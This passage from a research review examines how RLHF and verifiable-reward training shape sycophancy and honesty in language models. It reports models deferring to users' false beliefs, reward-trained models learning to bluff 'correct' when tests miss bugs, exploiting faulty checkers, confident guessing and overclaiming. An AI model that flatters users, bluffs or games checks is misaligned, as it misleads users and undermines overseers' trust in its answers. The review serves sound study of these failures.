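Developers don't all report the same measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for its August models, has sections on factual errors and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. This result doesn't show how the model's answers change when a user states a false belief.

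### Did the reward favour belief, or did the model's own preference decide?

A model may agree with false claims after RLHF because the reward favoured the evaluators' beliefs, or because the reward was neutral between true and false answers and left the model's existing tendency in place. In the formula for the best policy, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time before training would still agree 20 percent of the time after training with a neutral reward.

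Replacing the reward with an ideal one doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a neutral reward would also do worse than the ideal one. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling on 4,096 replies from a model they had told to deceive people. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model selected a sycophantic reply about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal preference model that always chose a truthful reply when there was one. The improvement that Wen and colleagues saw when they rewarded correctness is ambiguous for the same reason.

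Comparing a model's answers before and after optimisation is more informative. Across all the misconceptions, selecting replies with Claude 2's preference model reduced sycophancy, so the preference model favoured the truth overall in that test. Shapira and colleagues' experiment goes further by separating prompts according to which answer received more reward. As N grew, the rate of agreement rose on one group of prompts and fell on the other. A neutral reward would have left it unchanged, so the reward itself favoured the false answer on the first group.

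The reward in the flawed story experiment is closer to neutral, because a preference model that isn't shown the story has little basis for favouring the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same option about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before reinforcement learning, the model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5 percent of the time. Since training gave little reward for right answers, it seems to have strengthened an arbitrary habit rather than a preference for truth or for human belief.

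Researchers could test whose belief the reward follows by varying what raters and users know. If raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake only when they share the mistake, the reward follows the raters' beliefs. If they also prefer those answers when they know the right one, they are rewarding support for the user. A second test could use the same neutral reward to train models that start with different rates of false agreement. If the models' existing preferences determine how often they agree, the differences should remain after training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training had probably given it such a preference.

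## Where deference to users comes from and whether the model still knows the answer

Pretraining could teach a model to agree with users because people in conversation often agree with each other. Agreement could also be a reasonable response to evidence, since a user's statement may contain information that the model lacks.

### The dispute over base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting results from studies of base models. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published a test in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks which of two options the model supports. They found that large base models already tended to take the user's side, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the test's questions about language research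 on OpenAI's base models and found that they had little or no tendency to agree with users. Only some of the company's later fine-tuned models clearly did.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's PaLM models agreed with users' opinions more often when they were larger or had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Agreement rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10 percent at 540 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised agreement by 26 percent. Larger models may agree more partly because they are better at working out which option matches the user's view.

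*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) supports Perez and colleagues with a rerun on three open models, tested at each stage of training. The base models agreed with the user about 72 percent of the time, and the final versions agreed 92 to 94 percent of the time. A model that ignored the user would agree about half the time.

### Gap, push and flip

Most of these opinion questions have no right answer, so Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that do. They tested 13 *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from five lineages. Each lineage contained a base model and one or more assistants, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; the science test ARC-Challenge; TruthfulQA; and a set that Sharma and colleagues had used.

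The researchers asked each question on its own and again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Each time, they read the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters, and calculated three quantities:

- The *gap* is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one: gap = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer).
- The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces the gap: push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.
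- A *flip* happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.10, so the gap in log probability is ln(0.60/0.10), or 1.79. A second model gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.55. If the suggestion reduces each gap by 2, the first model's gap becomes −0.21, which puts the suggested answer ahead, while the second model still favors its own answer by 2.55. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but counting only changed answers would make the second look more resistant.

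Post-training made the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice about 2 to 20 times as large, but changed accuracy far less. As a result, when a suggestion came before the question, assistants changed fewer answers than their base models did, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences at least as much. The larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct.

### A ranking of sources that begins in pretraining

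Yao and colleagues then varied who made the suggestion and how. They selected ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's answer influenced a model more than the answer of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across all lineages and datasets, the base model and its final version agreed on which suggestion had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly kept a ranking of sources that pretraining had already produced.

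The differences between sources were small in base models. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. An endorsement from the professor or the user raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about one unit more than a mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This advantage grew to between two and four units in the final OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but changed little in the models built on Llama-3.1.

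Base models also failed to discount an unreliable source. The stranger who was almost always wrong influenced them about as much as a bare mention did, even in models with 70 billion parameters or more. A discount appeared only after post-training. It was small in most assistants but reached about four units in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

### What a truth-tracker would do with testimony

A truth-tracker should sometimes change its answer when someone disagrees, because testimony is evidence. Bayes' rule determines how far it should move. *BASIL* (2025) uses this rule as a standard, comparing a model's probabilities after it receives information with those that follow from its earlier ones. Applied to Yao and colleagues' measure, the rule gives

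push = ln [P(suggestion, if the suggested answer is right) / P(suggestion, if the model's own answer is right)]

Suppose a question has four options, and a professor is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The professor suggests B with probability 0.90 if B is right and 0.033 if another answer is right, so the suggestion should raise the log-odds of B by ln 27, or 3.3. For a stranger who is right only 5 percent of the time, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.317, so the same suggestion should lower the log-odds of B by 1.8.

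The models were partly reasonable by this rule. They ranked the professor above the unreliable stranger. The rule also prescribes the same push whatever the gap is, and the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between weakly and firmly held answers, even though the gap grew several-fold. But no suggestion ever pushed a model away from the suggested option. A user who insisted on an answer also tended to push models further than a professor who simply stated one, although insisting adds little evidence.

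Larger models gave more weight to expertise. The user's plain opinion carried half a unit more weight than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, and half a unit less in the largest. We would expect this if larger models tracked truth better, but a model that simulates human belief could learn the same ranking, because people who quote a professor usually go on to accept the professor's answer. Under either explanation, the models should have discounted the stranger's answer but didn't, since people rarely adopt an answer after calling its source almost always wrong.

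In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were similarly sensitive to sources. These models adopted a wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20 to 90 percent. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

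They also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. In one version of the prompt, the user would see the answer, while in the other only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would receive the answer. This is evidence against approval-seeking, but both prompts told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score. That instruction may have removed the incentive to please the user in both versions.

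A model that resists users' suggestions can also ignore good advice. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 percent. With credible sources, the rates were 27 and 98 percent, so Opus 5 also rejected most of the better-supported suggestions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then took two smaller open models and set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophantic answers. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less likely to accept corrections from experts and textbooks. Deference to users therefore seems to depend partly on the same weights as useful learning from context.

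### Giving way after an objection

Deference looks less reasonable when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues first tried an objection that gave no reason or alternative: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test kept most of their correct answers, including almost all of the fifth they held most firmly. The final assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held most weakly and 6 to 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

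Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12 to 52 percent of their answers. OLMo-2's post-trained versions gave up all of their firmest answers, the Mistral and Llama-3.1 assistants gave up nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5's assistant gave up about a quarter.

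A model that tracks truth would switch this readily only if the user were extremely reliable. With four options and a gap of 4.55, the user would have to be right about 97 percent of the time to justify a switch, compared with 67 percent for a gap of 1.79. A model that switches equally often at both gaps isn't weighing the user's word against its own evidence. Yao and colleagues call this compliance and attribute it to post-training, but Llama-3.1's base model also switched on about half of the questions, regardless of how strongly it had favored its original answer.

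Other experiments found that base models deferred to users much more. Yang and colleagues challenged right answers with up to four rebuttals, which progressed from simple disagreement to claims of authority, arguments and citations. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one story, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers entered "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's verdict, then had the user either state the opposite view or make a neutral remark. They subtracted the rate of changed verdicts after the neutral remark from the rate after the opposite view, because models often change such verdicts without any pressure.

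| Study | What it measured | Base models | Final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Firmest right answers dropped after a plain objection | Near 0% | 6–52% |
| Yang and colleagues | Right answers dropped after rebuttals | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Huang and Cai | Extra verdicts changed by an opposing opinion, Apertus v1 8B | 10 points | 30 points |

Differences in method explain at least some of the disagreement. A model that changes its answer after reading an argument with a citation may be responding to apparent evidence, and a plain objection provides almost none. A model may also abandon a verdict more easily when researchers wrote it than when the model reached it itself. Yao and colleagues measured only the probabilities of answer letters, whereas Yang and colleagues had another model grade free-form replies, which are harder to judge when they come from base models. The claim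 that deference comes from post-training therefore holds best for objections without any argument.

Models described as "base models" are also trained on very different data. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low until post-training began. If newer base models have seen more such data, that could explain why they agree with users more than OpenAI's older ones did.

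### Which stage of post-training matters

In the open models, most of the agreement with users was already present before preference training. Yang and colleagues compared versions fine-tuned on example answers with versions also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all nine combinations of model and test, the earlier version's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the later one's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

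Yao and colleagues found that the effect of post-training on deference depended on the developers' method. In Tülu-3, which is built on Llama-3.1, the version fine-tuned on example answers deferred most often after a plain objection, and preference training reduced this deference. In OLMo-2, each stage of post-training increased it. These results are compatible with the finding that preference models reward agreement on some prompts and correction on others. They don't rule out a larger effect in commercial assistants, especially where users rate answers to their own questions.

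Post-training can change which questions a model defers to users on, even when its average deference hardly changes. Two assistants built on the Llama-3.1 8B base model responded very differently to the peanut story. The opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes-3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's own assistant. Huang and Cai also tried to predict the fifth of questions on which the final Tülu-3 70B model would defer most. Predictions from its checkpoint after preference training had 90 percent precision, compared with 50 percent for predictions from another assistant built on the same base. Testing one assistant therefore provides little information about which questions a related one will defer on.

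### A sycophancy direction early in OLMo-3

A model forms a representation of sycophancy during pretraining, long before it behaves sycophantically by default. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. They had each checkpoint write about a character with a trait and a character with the opposite trait, then used the difference in average activations as a direction for that trait. One of the traits was sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of correctness.

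Usable directions for the four traits in the study appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though they continued to change as pretraining went on. Adding an early sycophancy direction to the finished assistant's activations made its answers more sycophantic, so post-training had kept a representation that formed during pretraining.

A model needs such a representation to write convincing flatterers, so having one doesn't mean it flatters users. In Huang and Cai's tests of the same model, its tendency to give way to users rose sharply only when instruction data was added to training, long after this direction had formed. The two results fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters and later training makes some of them more likely to appear.

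### Does the right answer survive?

Models that defer to users often still have the knowledge to answer correctly. Wei and colleagues tested this with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned PaLM models rejected these sums nearly every time, but the models tended to agree with the sums if the user claimed to believe them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models briefly on other kinds of statement, such as claims that a film review was positive, paired with user opinions unrelated to the truth. All but the smallest model went back to rejecting the false sums despite the user's opinion. Because this training contained no mathematics, it can't have taught them the right answers. The training worked well only when the researchers removed statements that the model couldn't judge correctly by itself, since a model can't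 learn to prefer the truth to an opinion if it doesn't know what is true.

This leaves open whether a model still represents the right answer when it gives the wrong one. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that it doesn't. They gave three models medical exam questions with wrong hints attributed to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The physician's hints lowered accuracy from about 60 percent without a hint to between 15 and 34 percent, and hints from lower-ranked people had less effect.

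Joswin and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct letter from activations on questions without hints, then applied them to the same questions with hints. When a physician's hint had changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell in the later layers from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The drop was smaller for less authoritative sources. The researchers concluded that the hint had erased the right answer.

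The probe results don't establish this. The probes were trained on questions without hints, where the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to output, so they could have learned to detect either one. With a hint, a probe that detects the coming output would choose the hinted letter, which would explain why accuracy fell far below chance. Some probes on Mallen and colleagues' quirky models failed in the same way, although the activations still contained the truth. Joswin and colleagues didn't train a probe on hinted questions, so they can't rule out that the activations still encoded the right answer in another form.

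One example suggests that a model can still know the correct answer when it defers to a user. Gemma had to choose the expected urine values for a patient with untreated diabetes and symptoms of a dangerous build-up of acid. It reasoned correctly that bicarbonate would be low, with or without a physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option in which bicarbonate was high. In another case, a hint also changed Qwen3 8B's reasoning. The model attributed a baby's caramel-like odour to a different disease, which made the hinted treatment appear correct. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these cases show that deference can change the conclusion alone or the stated facts too.

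*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that a user's opinion suppresses learned knowledge in later layers, but that claimed expertise makes little difference. Joswin and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the prompts. Users in the earlier study described their general skill level, often in a field unrelated to the question, while the physician in the later study had expertise that matched the medical questions. Ying and colleagues provide better evidence that information about the original answer survives, because their probe for sycophantic answers also detected new examples of them.

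A model might also recognise its own false answers when asked about them. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 200,000 examples from eight model families. As in the MASK benchmark, they compared a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure, for instance from a user who held a false view. If the two conflicted, they used GPT-5 to help decide whether the answer under pressure was a lie.

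The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Detectors for sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms of sycophancy but may only have learned to recognise agreement. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. A capable model can often identify a false answer afterwards, but it could do so by checking the answer again, so this doesn't show that it represented the truth while giving the false answer.

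The experiment also showed that researchers can easily mistake a model's uncertainty for lying. Adding a user's opinion sometimes changed answers at random, both towards that opinion and away from it. The original labels counted every change towards the user as sycophancy, and GPT-5 rejected many of those labels. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some prompts may change what the model believes, and that a model with low confidence may switch because of the wording, without concealing anything. Such a model would have had only a slight preference for the right answer to begin with.

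## Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

Human raters sometimes reward persuasive mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this by using a program to compare a final answer with a reference, run code on a set of tests, or check a proof line by line. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, so a convincing argument that ends in the wrong number gets no reward. Where people would get the answer wrong, this reward favours a model that tracks the truth over one that simulates people's beliefs.

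RLVR rewards any answer that the checking program accepts. For a sum with a known answer, that is the same as rewarding correctness. For code it isn't, because code can pass every test and still have a bug. As with human labels, a checker's systematic errors matter more than its random ones, because a model can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 survey of research on faulty checkers, adds that a model must be able to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its checker, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

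### A bluff that always pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a program can check one verdict but not the other. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. One function in the data should compute a term of an arithmetic progression but uses n − 2 where it needs n − 1. For the fifth term of a series that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, and a program can confirm the error.

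The model can also answer "correct", which no test can confirm. A reward based on tests therefore has to pay for "correct" whenever the tests find nothing wrong. If the tests miss a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while an honest attempt to show the bug pays only if the counterexample works. Three numbers describe the model's situation:

- *b* is the reward for "correct", which needs no evidence.
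- *r* is the reward for "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker accepts. A failed counterexample earns nothing.
- *p* is the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs that the checker accepts.

The researchers chose not to run the tests that would have caught the bugs, so that every buggy program represented one whose bug the tests miss. They ran most of their experiments on a simpler task in Datalog, a logic language, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In each problem, the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. Bluffing means claiming that the goal follows without proving it. When the goal doesn't follow, the honest answer is to say so and list everything that does, and a program can check that list.

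They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs, or underivable goals, that the model reports as such. A model that called every program buggy would score 100 percent, so they also recorded the model's verdicts on correct programs.

### When bluffing beats trying

The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem. It makes answers that earn more than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a group has *n* answers to a buggy program and *k* of them are bluffs. A bluff earns *b*, an attempt earns *pr* on average, and the group's average is [kb + (n − k)pr] / n. Subtracting that average from each kind of answer gives:

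- Bluff: (n − k)(b − pr) / n
- Attempt: k(pr − b) / n

The two always have opposite signs, and the larger of *b* and *pr* decides which is positive. If nothing else changes during training, honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1

When *p* is 0.77 and the payoff ratio r/b is 1.2, their product is 0.92, so bluffing should take over. At a ratio of 1.4, the product is 1.08, so honesty should survive. In a group of eight with two bluffs and *b* at 0.6, a bluff earns about 0.03 more than average at the lower ratio and about 0.04 less at the higher one. These differences are small, but training applies them at every step.

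The threshold depends on the model's ability. If only half of its counterexamples worked, the payoff ratio would have to exceed 2. A reward that keeps a strong model honest can therefore teach a weaker one to bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven combinations of model and task. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honesty of 20 percent or less. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also stayed honest, although this simple comparison implies that they should have collapsed.

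### The checker against a lottery

To explain those exceptions, the researchers replaced the checker with a random reward, which gave *r* for an honest verdict with probability *p*, whether or not the evidence was valid. The two rewards have the same expected value at the start of training, but the random reward does not increase as the model gets better at the task. The table shows the model's honesty at the end of training on the easier Datalog task, where it started at about 99 percent.

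| pr/b at the start | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | 94–96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them. In the runs that began with pr/b at 0.95, *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b to about 1.07. Below the threshold, bluffs replace attempts while the remaining attempts improve, and this is the race in the paper's title. If *p* rises far enough before the attempts disappear, honesty recovers. Otherwise the collapse looks permanent. Under the lottery, *p* does not change, and all nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed.

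The researchers also built a mathematical model of the race and recorded its forecast for a harder Datalog task at 0.92 before those runs finished. The forecast was a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovery for each run under the checker. None of the three recovered, although they ended at 20 to 47 percent honesty, compared with practically zero for the lottery.

### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs just above the threshold often became less honest before they recovered. At a pr/b of 1.25, one code model fell from 66 percent honesty to zero within 30 steps and had climbed back to only 39 percent by step 100. Correct programs cause this dip. "Correct" is the right answer on them, so training reinforces it, and early in training an update on one program shifts the verdict on nearly all of them. The fuller condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

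p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here κ is the pull from the correct programs relative to the pull from the buggy ones, and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on a verdict for the correct programs, their pull fades and κ falls. Training the same code model on buggy programs alone eliminated the dip, and honesty reached 92 percent by step 10, but by step 30 the model also called every correct program buggy.

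A large reward for finding bugs can cause the same error, leading models to report bugs in correct programs. At a pr/b of 2, two code models called 79 and 78 percent of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a pr/b of 3, they called only 45 and 52 percent correct. The researchers had estimated, from measurements taken before training, that false alarms would increase above a pr/b of about 2.2. Honesty rises from the start only when pr/b is above a threshold just below 2.2, so almost no payoff on code avoided both the initial dip in honesty and the false alarms.

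A better schedule starts with a large reward for honesty and cuts it after the model has improved. On the easier Datalog task, the researchers trained at a pr/b of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the payoff to a level at which pr/b would have been 0.95 for the original model. Honesty stayed between 89 and 99 percent. Models trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent before they recovered. On the harder task, the researchers first rewarded the model only for valid proofs and refutations, then switched to a payoff at which pr/b would have been 0.92 for the original model. Honesty never fell below 67 percent, while models that started at that payoff dropped to between 4 and 15 percent.

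These experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run. The reward used in the Datalog experiments was also avoidable, because a program can check both verdicts there. When models were rewarded only for valid evidence, honesty stayed above 90 percent. Developers cannot do this for the verdict "this program is correct" when they have only a set of tests.

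### A probe that still reads the truth

A model that has learned to bluff may still represent the right answer. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the Datalog model's activations to separate derivable goals from underivable ones, and did not change it afterwards. In the ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the easier task, the probe still separated the two kinds of goal with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

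The probe's scores for underivable and derivable goals were now much closer together. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable goals as derivable, much as the models did. Someone using that cutoff to detect bluffs would have missed most of them.

Common belief can't explain this result, because the researchers generated the logic problems and nobody holds an opinion about them. That makes it better evidence about truth than results from probes trained on facts like the location of Paris. But the probe might be detecting what remains of the model's tendency to give the honest verdict. That tendency could still be stronger on underivable goals after the model has stopped acting on it.

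### Fewer refusals and more confident errors

When a checker has a complete list of reference answers, a model can't bluff in this way, but it can guess. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used factual questions to compare ordinary assistants with versions trained to reason. The accuracy figures cover only questions that all models of a given size tried to answer. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

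| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| The same size after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| The same size after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

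The Qwen models stopped declining questions but became no more accurate, so they gave confident wrong answers to many questions they had previously declined. DeepSeek-R1 also declined far fewer questions, but its accuracy and calibration improved.

The checked reward can't be the only reason these models leave so few questions unanswered. Qwen models trained only to imitate written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning, left 102 and 76 questions unanswered, about as few as the models in the table. Tu and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has similar side effects, and that none of these effects is inevitable.

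### Rewards for calibrated doubt

Developers can change the reward so that overconfidence costs something. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
- A wrong answer earns −q².

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability *q* equals *p*, which gives *p*². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, stating 70 percent gives an average reward of 0.49, while claiming certainty gives 0.40.

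The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other question sets.

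| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty reduced accuracy almost not at all, and it improved calibration on questions the model had never trained on, where the ordinary reward made calibration worse. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of similar rewards, found that better calibration can even carry over to a different subject. A small model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, rivalling Gemini 2.5 Pro by some measures, even though it answered very few of the questions correctly.

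Another remedy gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p)λ is above zero, which means λ must be below p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school mathematics with a model that was right 70 percent of the time, so the limit was about 2.3. With λ slightly higher, at about 2.9, the model kept answering, probably because it improved during training. At about 9, the penalty was so harsh that the model stopped answering and said "I don't know" even to problems it could solve.

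Developers can also reward refusal only when it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models refuse unsolvable mathematics problems less often. Adding unsolvable problems to the training data, and rewarding the models for refusing them, restored the refusals.

### Random rewards that improved a model

A model can improve under RLVR for reasons other than the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards, some of them useless. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for right answers, 24.1 with rewards for particular wrong answers, and 21.4 with rewards decided by coin toss. On Llama and OLMo models, the useless rewards mostly failed to help or did harm.

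Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote Python code while reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without it. Training with any of the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to about 90 percent or more. In the revised version of the paper, they trace this increase to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the reward contains no information. Writing code more often can't explain the whole improvement in accuracy, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have added only about 11 points.

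Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, another 2025 study, repeated the experiment and again found large gains for Qwen but not for Llama. When shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the remainder for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama, according to *Checking the Checkers*. On a test it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 analysis of the trained model's activations, also concluded that the useless rewards had activated memorised answers. Other researchers report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family and attribute them to the strength of the starting model, so the explanation is still disputed.

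These explanations agree that the model could already produce the better answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a 2026 study of random rewards, trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of text instead of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction seems to have prompted useful behaviour, which random updates could then strengthen.

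RLVR can therefore draw out abilities from pretraining without teaching the model anything new about which answers are true, though it may do more in other settings. Tu and colleagues describe studies in which models without RLVR nearly matched trained ones when allowed as many attempts, but also one in which long training produced solutions that the original model never reached by sampling.

### Do the gains carry over to questions that no program can check?

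Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on checkable problems also improves open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and different rewards. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer, and the other from a model of human preferences that never saw a reference answer. A separate language model judged the conversations by comparing each reply with one from a competing model.

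| Training | MATH-500 | Conversations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by the preference model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Chat, scored by the preference model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on chat did. A model rewarded only for pleasing chat replies gained almost as much in mathematics as one rewarded for right answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model may itself detect good reasoning. Like the results with random rewards, this transfer from chat suggests that much of the gain in mathematics was easy to elicit.

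None of this measures truthfulness, because a judge can prefer a well-written falsehood. The experiment by Damani and colleagues is closer to a direct test, since it includes six other sets of questions whose known answers played no part in training. With the ordinary reward, accuracy on those questions hardly changed and calibration got worse, so rewarding right answers on the training questions didn't make the model more truthful on the others.

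Comparisons of finished models don't suggest that more capable models are more candid. *K-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of real requests from scientists, measured how often models claimed more than their work supported. The rate ranged from 6.4 to 68.2 percent and didn't follow overall quality. GPT-5.6 Luna overclaimed in 9.7 percent of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6 percent, although their overall scores were almost equal. These results don't show whether any particular training method caused the difference.

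*why do models task game* reports that, across many models, cheating on checkable tasks correlates with making up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. Training on checks that a model can game might encourage both behaviors, but the correlation might also arise because some developers care little about preventing either.

### Does reasoning make answers more honest?

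RLVR also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which could itself affect honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a drawback. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a pay rise by correcting the mistake. The model had to choose either immediately or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning.

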